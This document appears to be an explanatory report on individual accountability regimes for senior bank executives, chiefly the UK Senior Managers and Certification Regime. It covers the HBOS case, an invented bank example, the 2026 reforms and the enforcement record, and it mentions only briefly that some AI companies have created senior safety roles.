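# Individual accountability regimes for senior bank executives, and whether they could bind AI company leaders

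## Why regulators began to name individual executives

An individual accountability regime is a law that makes firms assign responsibilities to named senior people and places a legal duty on each of them, with personal consequences for breaching it. The best-known example is the United Kingdom's Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR), in force for banks since 2016. Australia and Ireland have passed similar laws. Hong Kong has rules for the managers in charge of a bank's core functions, and Singapore has guidelines. The United States and the European Union have no dedicated regime, according to PA Consulting's *Individual Accountability Regimes*, a comparison the Swiss government commissioned after the Credit Suisse crisis. American agencies pursue bankers under older and more general powers. Companies that train the most capable AI models face a version of the problem these laws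 address, and some have created senior safety roles even though no such law requires them to.

### The problem of diffuse responsibility

Suppose a bank sells loan insurance to customers who could never claim on it. A product team designed the policy, a sales director set the targets, the compliance department checked the paperwork, a committee approved the launch, and the board saw a revenue figure every quarter. When the complaints arrive, everyone involved can truthfully describe their own part, and no single part looks like the cause. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands.

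When responsibility within a bank is unclear, a regulator who wants to punish someone after a failure cannot show whose fault it was. Before a failure, people have little reason to look for problems, since knowing about one makes them easier to blame. Pay makes this worse, because bonuses go to individuals while losses fall on shareholders, customers or the state.

### The Approved Persons Regime

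Britain already had a law regulating individuals in finance when its banks failed in 2008. Andrew Green, a barrister who reviewed the conduct of the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the only regulator of British banks, describes it in *Report into the FSA's enforcement actions following the failure of HBOS* (Green, 2015). The law, passed in 2000, required the FSA to approve anyone who performed a "controlled function" at a financial firm, such as director, non-executive director or chief executive. The firm applied for approval and had to prove that its candidate was fit and proper, which the FSA judged by looking at honesty, competence and financial soundness.

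Approved people then had to follow seven Statements of Principle, three of which applied only to people with significant influence over the firm. These three already contained much of the language of the later regimes. A director had to take reasonable steps to organise the business so that it could be controlled effectively, had to manage it with due skill, care and diligence, and had to take reasonable steps to ensure that it complied with regulation.

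The FSA's own guidance allowed it to discipline individuals only where it had evidence of "personal culpability", meaning conduct that was deliberate or that fell below a reasonable standard in all the circumstances. A breach in the part of the bank a director ran was not enough. The FSA carried the burden of proof and, until June 2010, had two years from learning of the misconduct to issue a warning notice. Parliament then extended the limit to three years. Green judged the scheme ill-suited to a failed bank with many divisions, where strategy often resulted from collective decisions made over a long period.

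Regulators also tied approval to a job title. The principles referred to "the business of the firm for which he is responsible", which has little force if nobody has settled which business that is. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that the regime did not ensure anyone's responsibilities were adequately defined. Lord Turnbull, a member of the Commission, told the House of Lords that the regime served only to control entry into senior posts and sometimes failed even at that (Parallel Parliament's copy of the debate, *Banking*, 2013). By his count, the whole crisis and the conduct scandals around it had produced one fine and one negotiated agreement (Parallel Parliament, *Financial Services (Banking Reform) Bill Debate*, 2013).

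### HBOS

HBOS, which owned Halifax and Bank of Scotland, is the best-documented case. When it collapsed in 2008, Lloyds took it over with government backing and then needed £20 billion of taxpayers' money itself (Scottish Financial Review, *HBOS managers to face no action after 6-year probe*, 2022).

The FSA investigated one of the bank's senior managers, Peter Cummings, who had run the corporate lending division. The division's losses for 2008 came to almost £6.7 billion. In 2012 the FSA fined him £500,000 and barred him from some roles in the industry. It publicly censured Bank of Scotland but sought no fine, although its staff thought the misconduct serious enough for a £100 million fine, which would have been a record. It never investigated Andy Hornby, the group chief executive, or Lord Stevenson, the chairman, even though the international and treasury divisions also had very large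 losses. Cummings told Green that his conduct had been reasonable and that the board had always supported it, which is a clear example of the defence that a decision was collective.

Green concluded that the scope of the investigation was not reasonable and that the FSA should at least have investigated Hornby from early 2009. To open an investigation, the FSA legally needed only circumstances suggesting that a person might be guilty of misconduct. In March 2010 FSA officials accepted that Hornby's case met this threshold but still decided not to proceed. Sir Hector Sants, the FSA's former chief executive, and Margaret Cole, its former head of enforcement, defended leaving him out at the start. They argued that investigating him would have been a monumental task, with no direct evidence of his personal culpability to start from. Green agreed that the FSA could fairly consider the size of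 the task, but found that nobody there had done so in those first months.

It was also hard to identify who at the FSA was responsible for picking only Cummings. Green traced the choice to a meeting on 9 January 2009, which left no clear record and which none of the four participants could remember. None of the officials he interviewed took responsibility for the decision. Three members of staff had asked why Cummings was the only name, and none appears to have received an answer.

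Regulators tried again in January 2016, when the FSA's two successors opened new investigations. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) polices conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, oversees the soundness of banks. By then time limits had ruled out fines, so the two authorities could only decide whether to ban any of the former managers from senior roles. In August 2022 the Bank of England announced that they had gathered more than 2 million documents and would take no action. The investigations cost an estimated £7,238,000, according to the Bank of England's *Cost of the investigations into HBOS Senior Managers* (2022). The authorities' announcement gave no reasons, so it is hard to know whether the decision-makers thought the managers were fit for office or thought the case could no longer be proved.

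HBOS is weaker support for naming executives than it first appears. Green readily identified Hornby as responsible for the bank's overall control systems and for board-level oversight of risk. The FSA could therefore have pursued at least one executive in 2009, but it did not decide to do so. A formal allocation of responsibilities would have made Hornby harder to overlook and might have made a case against him easier to win, but it would not have given the FSA more staff or made it more willing to bring a case it might lose. The Commission made a similar point when it observed that criminal enforcement of insider trading law had improved less because the law changed than because regulators committed time and money to seeing cases through.

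### What the Parliamentary Commission concluded

Parliament set up the Commission in July 2012, after it emerged that traders had manipulated LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate. The Conservative MP Andrew Tyrie chaired it, and its members came from both Houses and included the Archbishop of Canterbury. The background was the bank rescues, on which the state's cash outlay had peaked at £133 billion, more than £2,000 for every person in the country.

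The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards found that senior bankers had relied on two excuses. The first was ignorance, which the Commission thought was not always accidental. Executives knew that no one would punish them for what they could not see, so they had a reason not to look. Some did not even know that their own bank's bonus schemes strongly encouraged staff to mis-sell. The second excuse, used when an executive plainly did know, was that everyone had taken part in the decision. The Commission called this the "Murder on the Orient Express defence", after the Agatha Christie novel in which all the suspects share the killing. Together the excuses formed an "accountability firewall" that regulators had rarely got through.

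This diagnosis rests on testimony and the records of failed banks. The Commission did not compare those banks with similar ones where responsibilities had been clear, so its claim that they behaved badly because nobody was accountable is plausible but remains an inference. The Commission also blamed the implicit state guarantee, badly designed pay, weak boards and the regulators themselves, and conceded that new rules for individuals could not resolve all of these problems.

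The Commission considered other remedies. The government had proposed a presumption that directors of a failed bank should not hold such a post again. The Commission thought this a blunt instrument that would deter new directors from joining a struggling bank, and noted that it would probably not have applied to most of the recent scandals, including HBOS. Banks favoured a professional body with its own code, which the Commission supported in principle but expected to take at least a generation. In the meantime, it recommended a "Senior Persons Regime" for the people who really ran banks, with a lighter licensing system for staff below them. Parliament enacted a version of this as the SMCR. Much of the detail went into the statute because confidence in financial regulators was low at the time. The UK government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026) gives this history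 to explain why ministers now want to move some of that detail back into the regulators' rulebooks.

### From a name to a consequence

Accountability regimes differ in scope and severity, but they follow the same four steps: they assign a responsibility, attach a duty, keep evidence, and impose a consequence. The Commission's proposals include all four.

Every key activity and every key risk is assigned to one senior person. Committees can still take decisions and managers can still delegate tasks, but the named person remains responsible. The Commission reasoned that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere", so it allowed sharing only where a responsibility came with the office, such as membership of the board. It also wanted the allocation on paper to match real power inside the bank, so that a junior figurehead could not be made responsible for a dangerous business.

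The named executive usually has a duty to take reasonable steps, meaning what a competent person in that post would do to prevent a failure. An executive who meets this standard should escape sanction even if the bank fails. The Commission wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Once a regulator had won a case against the bank and shown that the executive held the relevant responsibility, the executive would have to prove that they had taken all reasonable steps. Parliament later abandoned that reversal.

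Judging an executive's steps years later requires a record of them. The Commission proposed a handover certificate, in which a departing executive would write down how they had exercised each responsibility and what problems their successor should know about. Because this record could help clear executives as well as implicate them, they would have their own reason to maintain it.

Regulators could already levy very large fines and ban people from the industry for life. The Commission thought these civil penalties were heavy enough but needed to be used. It also recommended a new criminal offence of reckless misconduct in managing a bank, and deferring bonuses for up to ten years so that firms could cancel them if misconduct came to light.

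The steps depend on each other. The Approved Persons Regime had a duty and a set of penalties, but the duty was attached to job titles, so regulators rarely used the penalties. The steps are also meant mainly to prevent failures. An executive who knows they are named as responsible for a particular risk should ask about it earlier and more persistently, but counting fines cannot confirm this prediction.

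### Culture supervision, the other answer

Regulators have also tried to deal with misconduct at the level of the group through culture supervision, in which they directly assess the behaviour, norms and decision-making inside a firm. Supervisors may interview staff, run surveys, read minutes or watch a board at work, and then tell the firm what they found.

Culture supervision and an accountability regime would address the bonus schemes that encouraged mis-selling in different ways. An accountability regime would make one named executive responsible for sales incentives, giving that executive a personal reason to find out what the schemes were doing. A culture supervisor would go to the sales floor and ask why people who saw the harm kept quiet, whom they feared, and what their managers praised. The theory is that staff follow the example of colleagues and immediate superiors, so a bank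 can go wrong without any single person failing in an identifiable duty.

Black and Kershaw (2013), two law professors at the London School of Economics, told the Commission that regulators should work with senior management on "ethical stress testing", in which people throughout a firm would work through ethically difficult scenarios. The Commission, however, thought stand-alone programmes to improve culture were likely to fail as long as breaking the code paid better than keeping it. It was criticising the banks' own value statements and training rather than outside assessment, but part of the objection applies to both, because a supervisor who finds a bad culture still has to get somebody to change it. The Commission also accepted that good intentions at the top do little unless behaviour changes in the middle and at the bottom, and a law aimed at a few dozen executives affects behaviour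 there only indirectly.

These approaches can influence each other. After a scandal in which lenders wrongly denied customers cheaper tracker mortgages, the Central Bank of Ireland reviewed behaviour and culture in financial firms in 2018 and concluded that individual accountability was central to improving culture. PA Consulting identifies this as the origin of the Irish regime. Australia first applied its law to banks, then widened it after a royal commission into financial misconduct.

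| Country | Regime | Start | Sectors covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Senior Managers and Certification Regime (SMCR) | 2016; extended in 2018 and 2019 | Banks, building societies, credit unions and the largest investment firms; then insurers; then most other authorised financial firms |
| Australia | Banking Executive Accountability Regime (BEAR), replaced by the Financial Accountability Regime (FAR) | BEAR 2018; FAR 2024, extended in 2025 | Banks and other deposit-takers; from 2025 also insurers and superannuation (pension) trustees |
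| Ireland | Individual Accountability Framework (IAF), including the Senior Executive Accountability Regime (SEAR) | Conduct standards December 2023; SEAR July 2024 | Conduct standards: all authorised financial firms. SEAR: at first about 150 banks, insurers and investment firms |

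## How a bank's responsibilities are assigned to named people in the UK

The SMCR divides a bank's staff into three groups. Senior managers hold the top jobs and need a regulator's approval before they start. Certified staff hold less senior jobs in which they could still cause serious harm, and the bank itself must check every year that they are fit for the work. Almost everyone else only has to follow a short set of Conduct Rules, which also apply to the first two groups. In 2026 the government and the regulators began to simplify this structure, and their latest proposals would abolish certification.

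Calder Bank, an invented example, has 2,000 staff and £11 billion of assets, including £8 billion of mortgages, car loans and credit card balances. It rents its main computer systems from an outside supplier. Like any bank, it must screen its customers and payments for money laundering and fraud. It must decide who is responsible for retail lending, for IT and for preventing financial crime.

### Functions, prescribed responsibilities and the rule against gaps

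The regulators publish a numbered list of senior management functions. SMF1 is the chief executive, SMF2 the finance chief, SMF4 the chief risk officer, SMF9 the chair of the board and SMF24 the chief operations officer, who usually runs technology. Other numbers cover the head of internal audit, the chairs of the main board committees and the money laundering reporting officer. One person can hold several functions, and in a small firm may hold them all.

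The main weakness of the Approved Persons Regime was that it relied on a list of job titles, so the SMCR adds prescribed responsibilities. The FCA and the PRA each list duties that a bank must give to a named senior manager, however it organises itself. These include countering financial crime, protecting client money, making sure the bank complies with the SMCR, and two duties concerning the firm's culture.

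Because no list of responsibilities can cover everything a bank does, the FCA's rulebook requires a bank to ensure that a senior manager always has overall responsibility for each of its activities, business areas and management functions. Overall responsibility is the highest level of responsibility below the board. The person who holds it directs the area, briefs the board on it and brings decisions about it to the board. If that person holds no other senior management function, the bank has to put them forward for SMF18, the "other overall responsibility" function.

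### Three assignments at Calder Bank

Anna Marsh runs retail lending and does not sit on the board. The PRA's function for heads of key business areas, SMF6, covers only divisions with at least £10 billion of assets and more than a fifth of the bank's revenue. Marsh's division is too small, so Calder registers her under SMF18 instead.

Suppose Calder instead appointed two co-heads, Marsh for mortgages and a colleague for car loans and cards. The arrears team chases late payments on all three products, but neither co-head's job description includes it. If the team starts charging unlawful fees, both co-heads can truthfully say they were not responsible for the team. Calder has broken the rule against gaps, but the regulator has no named executive to pursue for the fees.

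The co-heads could also share the whole division. The regulators accept this where a bank can justify it, for example in a job share, and they presume that each person is responsible for everything. On paper, this leaves no part of the division without a responsible person. In practice, each co-head may assume that the other is watching the arrears team, and each can again argue in their defence that the decision was a joint one.

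Responsibility for IT goes to David Okoro, the chief operations officer. Calder can pay a supplier to run its systems, but the bank still answers to the regulator for them. Several executives are involved with the contract. The finance chief negotiated the price, the head of information security reports to the chief risk officer, and Okoro deals with the supplier day to day. If Okoro's responsibility is recorded only as "IT operations", it is unclear who should have tested whether the supplier could restore the systems after a crash. Calder needs to write down that he answers for the whole outsourced service, including the choice of supplier and the recovery plans.

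Financial crime is a prescribed responsibility, and Calder gives it to Ruth Reid, the chief risk officer, who supervises the money laundering reporting officer. The screening software runs on the supplier's systems. One weekend the supplier installs an update, and for six weeks payments to several countries skip the checks. Okoro knows about the update but not that it affects screening, and Reid, who is responsible for the policy, does not know about the update at all. Calder had assigned both areas to someone, but it could have avoided the failure by also deciding which of the two must approve changes to the screening software and recording the decision against both names.

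If Calder belonged to a larger group, it would also have to consider people at the parent company, because SMF7 covers anyone elsewhere in the group who has significant influence over how the bank runs its regulated business. Without SMF7, a group executive could set Marsh's lending targets while only Marsh was accountable for the results. It is hard to define who has enough influence to be covered. In the consultation behind the PRA's *PS12/26* (2026), the policy statement for its first set of reforms, 22 respondents commented on SMF7, and seven of them thought the PRA's clarifications would materially increase the number of senior managers.

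### Statements and maps

Calder must write a statement of responsibilities for each senior manager and send it to the regulator with the application for approval. It must revise the statement when the manager's responsibilities change significantly. It must also keep a responsibilities map, a single document showing the whole management structure, including reporting lines, committees and who is responsible for each area.

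The two documents can be checked against each other. Marsh's statement would look complete on its own because it doesn't mention the arrears team, but the map shows that team with no senior manager above it. The documents also record who was responsible for what on a particular date, so a regulator investigating years later does not have to reconstruct this from emails and old organisation charts.

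These documents are limited because the bank writes them. If the chief executive regularly overrules Marsh on pricing, her statement will name the wrong person for pricing decisions, and the map will show the reporting line but not who usually decides.

### Approval, temporary cover and handover

Before a new senior manager starts, the bank must satisfy itself that the candidate is fit and proper. It checks criminal records and collects regulatory references, in which employers from the previous six years disclose disciplinary findings and doubts about the candidate's fitness. The regulator then assesses the candidate itself and can refuse approval. It has a legal limit of three months to decide, which the government wants to shorten to two. The PRA cut its median decision time from 62 days in the winter of 2024–25 to 28 days a year later. The FCA (2026) reported in April that it was deciding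 94.7% of applications within two months.

When somebody in a senior role falls ill or leaves suddenly, a bank may not have time to get a replacement approved. The 12-week rule lets an unapproved person fill the role if the vacancy is temporary or reasonably unforeseen. Until April 2026, the bank had to find a candidate and obtain approval within those 12 weeks. Now it has 12 weeks to apply, and the regulator then has three months to decide, so an unapproved stand-in can fill a senior post for almost six months.

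As a condition of the longer period, the regulators now apply the Conduct Rules for senior managers to stand-ins as well. A stand-in still cannot take on prescribed responsibilities. If Reid goes on sick leave, her deputy can run the risk department, but Calder must move responsibility for financial crime to another approved manager, who may know much less about it than the deputy. Three respondents asked the PRA to let stand-ins hold prescribed responsibilities, since stand-ins would now face senior managers' standards anyway.

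When a senior manager leaves for good, the bank must take all reasonable steps to give the successor the information needed to do the job. The Parliamentary Commission had wanted the departing executive to sign a certificate, but the final rules place the duty on the bank. The FCA's guidance treats a note from the predecessor as one good way to meet it. The handover protects the successor, who could otherwise inherit a known problem without being told. Okoro's replacement, for example, needs to know that the supplier failed its last recovery test. Once the handover note mentions the failure, the replacement can hardly claim not to have known about it.

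### Certified staff and the Conduct Rules

Employees other than the few approved executives can also damage a bank. The Bank of England's *Strengthening accountability in banking* (2014), the consultation that first set out the regime, proposed certification for employees who could pose a risk of significant harm to the firm or its customers. In practice these include traders, mortgage advisers and the managers of other certified staff. The bank, rather than the regulators, assesses every year whether they are fit and proper and issues their certificates.

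At Calder, Marsh's mortgage advisers and their managers need certificates. If an adviser has misled customers, Calder must decide whether it can honestly renew the certificate. If it dismisses the adviser, the next bank to offer them a certified job must ask Calder for a regulatory reference. Across the industry, about 139,000 people perform some 261,000 certified functions, according to the law firm Katten's *FCA And PRA Consult On Phase Two Of SM&CR Reforms* (2026).

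The Conduct Rules reach furthest. They bind nearly everyone at a bank apart from staff in supporting jobs such as catering and security. The FCA's rules are, in shortened form:

| Who must follow them | Rules |
|---|---|
| All staff covered by the Conduct Rules | Act with integrity. Act with due skill, care and diligence. Be open and cooperative with regulators. Pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly. Observe proper standards of market conduct. Act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, where the FCA's Consumer Duty applies. |
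| Senior managers, in addition | Take reasonable steps to ensure that your area is controlled effectively. Take reasonable steps to ensure that it complies with regulation. Take reasonable steps to delegate only to suitable people, and oversee what they do. Tell the regulators anything they would reasonably expect to know. |

The rules for senior managers resemble the old Statements of Principle but now cover delegation explicitly. Marsh may delegate the arrears team to a deputy, but she must choose the deputy sensibly and keep checking the deputy's work. Ordinary employees can also personally breach a Conduct Rule, and the bank must tell the regulators when it disciplines someone for a breach.

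### The 2026 reforms

In July 2025 the government and both regulators set out to halve the burden of the SMCR. They split the work into phases because Parliament had written much of the regime into statute. Phase 1 covered what the regulators could change by themselves. The FCA's *PS26/6* (2026) and the PRA's parallel statement brought most of these changes into force on 24 April 2026.

Apart from the new deadline for temporary cover, these changes were small. Firms no longer certify the same person several times for overlapping functions, which the FCA expected to reduce the number of certified roles by about 15%. They can report changes to statements and maps within a six-month window, sending only the latest version. To allow for inflation since 2019, the FCA also raised by 30% many of the thresholds above which a non-bank firm counts as "enhanced" and faces the fullest requirements.

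Phase 2 goes much further and needs new law. The government introduced the Financial Services and Markets Bill in the Lords on 19 May 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. The Bill would take much of the SMCR out of statute and leave the detail to the regulators. On 22 October the FCA and the PRA began consulting on how they would use this freedom (CP26/37 and CP14/26), and both consultations are open until 22 January 2027. They expect to publish final rules in the first half of 2027 and to apply them in the second half, if the Bill has passed. The National Law Review (2026) describes the main proposals for banks.

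| Part of the regime | Rule now | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Entry to senior roles | A regulator approves every senior manager | The bank only notifies the regulator for some roles, including head of internal audit, head of key business area, senior independent director and the chairs of the risk, audit and remuneration committees. Chief executive, chair, finance, risk and operations still need approval |
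| Other overall responsibility (SMF18) | Covers people who run an area but hold no other function | Abolished, with responsibilities passing to other senior managers |
| Prescribed responsibilities | Separate FCA and PRA lists | The FCA keeps only those for the senior managers regime, financial crime and client assets, plus outsourced internal audit at enhanced firms. The PRA shortens its list |
| Statements and maps | Banks send updates to the regulators | Banks keep them up to date and supply them on request |
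| Temporary cover | 12 weeks to apply | 18 weeks to apply |
| Certification | Annual check and certificate | Abolished. The PRA would still require reasonable steps to ensure that people in these roles have good repute and integrity |
| Conduct Rules training | All reasonable steps to ensure that staff understand the rules | The FCA would require firms to tell staff which rules apply and what follows from a breach. The PRA would require nothing in its place |

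A bank would check a notified manager itself and could send the notice up to three months before the start date. The regulator would acknowledge the notice without assessing the person, but could require approval in exceptional cases, such as when it had serious concerns about how the bank was run. The PRA expects about 43% fewer applications for approval, according to Legal 500's *Regulators Announce A Sea Change For SMCR* (2026).

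The PRA changed its position on temporary cover within months. In April it refused to allow more than 12 weeks, arguing that a longer period might come to seem normal and weaken banks' succession planning. In October it proposed allowing 18 weeks. The PRA would still require the vacancy to be temporary or reasonably unforeseen, while the FCA would ask only whether the firm was using the rule reasonably. A bank could therefore face different tests for different vacancies. The FCA has asked whether it would be simpler to keep the stricter test for its own functions at banks, according to the law firm Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026).

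### The regulators' reasons

Cost is the main argument for the proposals. The FCA puts the annual cost of complying with the regime at £434.5 million and expects the proposals to cut it by about 53%, a saving that EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026) puts at £229.9 million. The regulators estimate a total saving of around £2 billion over ten years. Certification accounts for £133 million of the annual saving, or a little over £950 for each certified person.

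The FCA also thinks that certification duplicates other rules. Those rules already require firms to employ competent staff and to check their honesty and ability on appointment and whenever there is reason to. Most of the 58 respondents to the Treasury's consultation wanted certification removed from the statute. The UK government reported that large firms described thousands of repeated assessments from which they learned little, and that several respondents called the certificate a formality.

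According to a second National Law Review (2026) article, the regulators think firms have overused SMF18 as a catch-all, which has produced more senior managers than necessary. Ministers considered changing the law so that the regulators could cut the number of functions, but concluded that the regulators already had that power. The regulators could therefore have abolished SMF18 at any time.

The FCA (2026) also said, in its full policy statement on Phase 1, that the reforms advance its secondary objective of supporting the country's competitiveness and economic growth. The government announced the 50% target before the regulators had worked out which requirements to drop, and their estimate came out slightly above it. The estimate may still be right, but the order of events is a reason to look closely at what the cuts remove.

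### What the reforms weaken

The duty and the consequences would stay almost the same. Notified managers would have the same duty of responsibility as approved ones, follow the same Conduct Rules and still appear on the public register. Banks would report senior managers' breaches as they do now. The HBOS case suggests that these are the most important parts to keep, because the FSA had a name and a legal power there but did not use them.

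Responsibilities would be assigned more loosely below the top few executives. Without SMF18, Calder would have to move responsibility for retail lending from Marsh to someone who holds another function, probably the chief executive. Marsh would keep running the division as a delegate. The FCA would make this easier by changing its guidance to allow more delegation and layers of management, according to A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026). The chief executive would then answer for £8 billion of loans on top of their other responsibilities, while Marsh, who knows most about the loans, would leave the senior managers regime. With certification gone too, she would face the Conduct Rules and her employer's own checks, but not the duty of responsibility. Some respondents to the Treasury warned that cutting too many functions could open gaps or overload the remaining senior managers.

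Alternatively, this could put responsibility where the Commission wanted it, with the person who has the real power. If the chief executive sets Marsh's targets and approves her budget, naming the chief executive is more accurate. Which reading is right depends on the bank, and regulators would rely on banks to name the right person while seeing fewer documents.

The evidence would also be weaker under the proposals. Regulators currently receive updated statements of responsibilities, so they hold copies that date from before any failure. They would instead ask for statements when needed, and banks would have to keep old versions for six years. The FCA and the PRA opened their HBOS investigations more than seven years after the bank collapsed, by which time a six-year rule would have allowed it to discard the relevant statements. A careful bank would keep them longer, particularly after a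 scandal, but the rule is meant for less careful banks.

Critics of replacing approval with notification mainly worry about unsuitable appointments. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* fear that the change could make these more likely. A minority of respondents to the Treasury worried that banks would appoint unsuitable people under pressure from a parent company, and that supervisors would learn less about turnover among senior managers. These concerns have some force because the roles affected include the head of internal audit and the chairs of the risk and audit committees. Their job is to challenge the executives, so a chief executive who dislikes being challenged has a reason to influence who is appointed. However, the regulators would keep their power to step in, and would have more time for the appointments they still approve.

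Losing regulatory references for certified staff may matter more than losing the certificate. Almost everyone passes the annual assessment, so it probably identifies few unsuitable people. A regulatory reference can disclose to a new employer that someone was dismissed for misconduct, which ordinary references often leave out. The FCA accepts that its proposals could introduce risk, and has asked whether to keep some certified roles and some reference requirements, according to the law firm Macfarlanes' *SMCR Reform* (2026). Keeping the references while dropping the annual assessment would preserve much of the protection and probably still save a good part of the £133 million.

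*FCA proposes scrapping Certification Regime in SM&CR overhaul* (Recamara, 2026) reported that the LMA, which represents insurers in the Lloyd's market, has called for the changes to be implemented faster. If the Bill passes in its present form, the regulators could later restore requirements or remove more of them by consulting on their own rules, without returning to Parliament.

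## The duty to take reasonable steps and the UK enforcement record

A regulator can use a statement of responsibilities to identify whom to investigate after a failure, but must also prove misconduct to punish that person. Parliament created the duty of responsibility to make this easier, but in the ten years since it took effect no regulator appears to have used it. UK regulators have fined senior managers under other rules instead, mostly the Conduct Rules.

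### What the regulator has to prove

Section 66A(5) of the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* sets out when a senior manager is guilty of misconduct because of something their firm did. The FCA has to show four things:

1. The person was a senior manager of the firm at the time, with a regulator's approval for that role.
2. The firm was breaking a regulatory requirement at that time.
3. The person was then responsible for managing an activity in which the breach occurred.
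4. The person did not take the steps that one could reasonably expect of someone in their position to stop the breach from occurring or continuing.

Section 66B, in Part V of the same Act, gives the PRA the same power over managers of the firms it supervises.

At Calder Bank, the invented example, some payments skipped the money laundering checks for six weeks after a software update. The FCA would first need to show that Calder broke a rule, for instance by having poor controls over system changes. The failure alone would not be enough, since a well-run bank can also suffer a software fault. Ruth Reid, who is responsible for financial crime, and David Okoro, who is responsible for the outsourced systems, could both face action, because the law covers anyone who manages any of the activities involved. It also covers continuing breaches, so if Reid left after two weeks, her successor would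 have to take reasonable steps to find and close the gap.

The duty applies only to people a regulator has approved, so Reid's deputy would not owe it while standing in for her under the 12-week rule.

Banks often settle enforcement cases early in return for a discount of up to 30% on the fine. Under *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action*, the part of the FCA's handbook on when it brings cases, findings against a bank do not bind a manager who took no part in the proceedings. If Calder settled, Reid could still argue that Calder had broken no rule, and the FCA would have to prove the breach in its case against her.

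### The reversed burden of proof

Parliament at first accepted the Commission's reversed burden of proof and wrote it into the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013, which required the manager to prove the fourth element.

In October 2015 the Treasury announced that it would extend the SMCR to nearly all financial firms and drop the reversal of the burden of proof. It argued that the reversal would be disproportionate across so many firms, many of them small. Banks had lobbied against it, and some lawyers doubted it was compatible with the right to a fair trial. Tracey McDermott, then the FCA's acting chief executive, said the industry's preoccupation with the reversal risked distracting managers from the rest of the regime.

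Section 25 of the Bank of England and Financial Services Act 2016 put the burden of proof on the regulators by adding the absence of reasonable steps to the list of things they must show. The SMCR had started for banks on 7 March 2016, but the duty took effect only on 10 May, with the burden already on the regulators, so the earlier version, which put the burden on executives, never applied to anyone.

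The argument for the reversal was that managers know best what they did and why, while a regulator has to work it out years later from emails and minutes. The argument against it was that a manager who has left the bank may no longer have access to those records, and could be fined and lose their career for failing to prove they did nothing wrong. Under the 2016 version, the manager wins if their conduct is unclear. This matters most in large banks, where events are hardest to reconstruct and where the Commission had found the worst evasion of responsibility.

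### What counts as reasonable steps

The FCA compares the manager with a competent person in the same post, with the same responsibilities, at the same time and in the same circumstances. This should protect managers from hindsight, because a warning that looks obvious after a collapse may have been one of hundreds at the time.

Before the FCA judges whether a manager took reasonable steps, it has to establish what the manager was responsible for. It starts with the statement of responsibilities and the responsibilities map, but also uses minutes, emails, phone recordings and interviews to see how the firm worked in practice. If Calder's chief executive regularly overruled Anna Marsh on loan pricing, the emails could show who was really in charge, regardless of her statement of responsibilities.

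The handbook then gives a non-exhaustive list of 18 considerations. Several address the two excuses the Commission heard from bankers, that they did not know about a problem and that everyone took part in the decision. On ignorance, the FCA considers whether managers made sure they received adequate reports, sought explanations of anything they did not understand, and obtained independent expert advice where they needed it. It also considers whether they monitored highly profitable business and unusual transactions closely enough. On collective decisions, it considers whether it was reasonable to decide jointly, and whether the manager read up on the matter beforehand and contributed with reasonable skill and care.

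The FCA expects a manager who delegates work to choose and oversee the delegate properly and to keep an adequate understanding of that work. It also considers how long the manager had been in the job, whether they received a proper handover, and how quickly they dealt with problems once they knew or should have known of them. It expects less day-to-day involvement from a non-executive director than from an executive.

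The list covers what managers should consider but not how much is enough. Eleven organisations and individuals responded when the FCA consulted on it, and almost all supported it. One asked for a single list shared with the PRA. The FCA declined in its *Guidance on the duty of responsibility* (2017), explaining that both authorities expected the same steps and that neither set of guidance was prescriptive. Respondents also said they expected the FCA to take more action against senior individuals, especially in large, complex firms. Because the standard is so open, managers have a reason to keep records of every step they take.

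### Other routes to a penalty

Regulators can punish an individual for breaking a Conduct Rule, or for being knowingly concerned in a firm's breach, without relying on the duty of responsibility. They can also combine these grounds in one case. Prosecutors can charge the most serious failures under a separate criminal offence.

| Ground | Whom it covers | What the authorities must prove |
|---|---|---|
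| Duty of responsibility | Approved senior managers | The firm broke a rule in an area the person managed at the time, and the person did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop it |
| Breach of a Conduct Rule | Approved people, other employees and directors | The person broke a rule that applied to them personally |
| Knowing concern in a firm's breach | Approved people, other employees and directors | The firm broke a rule, and the person took part knowing the relevant facts |
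| Criminal offence | Senior managers of banks, building societies and the largest investment firms | A decision caused the institution to fail, the person knew of that risk, and their conduct fell far below what one could reasonably expect |

The duty overlaps heavily with Senior Manager Conduct Rule 2, which requires reasonable steps to comply with regulation. The duty applies only when the firm has committed a breach, while the Conduct Rule concerns the manager's own behaviour. In Conduct Rule cases the FCA still requires evidence of personal culpability, a test it inherited from the Approved Persons Regime. Since the regulator carries the burden of proof under both, the duty is close to a Conduct Rule with one extra element to prove, the firm's breach.

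Knowing concern suits cases where an executive took an active part in the wrongdoing, but it is of little use against one who failed to look into it, since ignorance of the facts is a defence.

The criminal offence in section 36 of the 2013 Act carries up to seven years in prison. It covers taking a decision, agreeing to it or failing to prevent it. The Commission had proposed an offence of reckless misconduct in managing a bank, but Parliament tied the final version to the institution's failure, so a reckless decision is not a crime under section 36 if the bank survives. If the bank fails, prosecutors must separate the effect of one decision from all the other causes. That would be hard in a case like HBOS, which made large losses in its international and treasury divisions as well as on Peter Cummings's lending. The offence came into force in March 2016, so it cannot apply to the 2008 failures.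 No prosecution under it has been reported.

### The published cases

| Person | Conduct | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Jes Staley, chief executive of Barclays | Tried to identify a whistleblower | £642,430 in total from the FCA and PRA |
| Jes Staley (second case) | Approved a misleading letter to the FCA | About £1.1 million and a ban |
| Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of TSB | Relied too heavily on a supplier's assurances before an IT migration | £81,620 |
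| Iain Hunter, chief executive of Wyelands Bank | Failures in how he ran and controlled the bank | £118,808 and a ban |
| Carlos Fuenmayor, chief executive of BancTrust | Did not tell the FCA about foreign investigations | £99,600, under challenge |
| Paul Taylor, chief executive of Blue Horizon Asset Management | Falsified documents while trying to buy a bank | £489,000 and a ban |
| Esmeralda Toni, managing director of Blue Horizon | Helped to falsify the documents | £121,200 and a ban |
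| Jeffrey Dawkins, chief executive of Vector Wealth | Acted as a front for a disqualified director | £269,333 and a ban |
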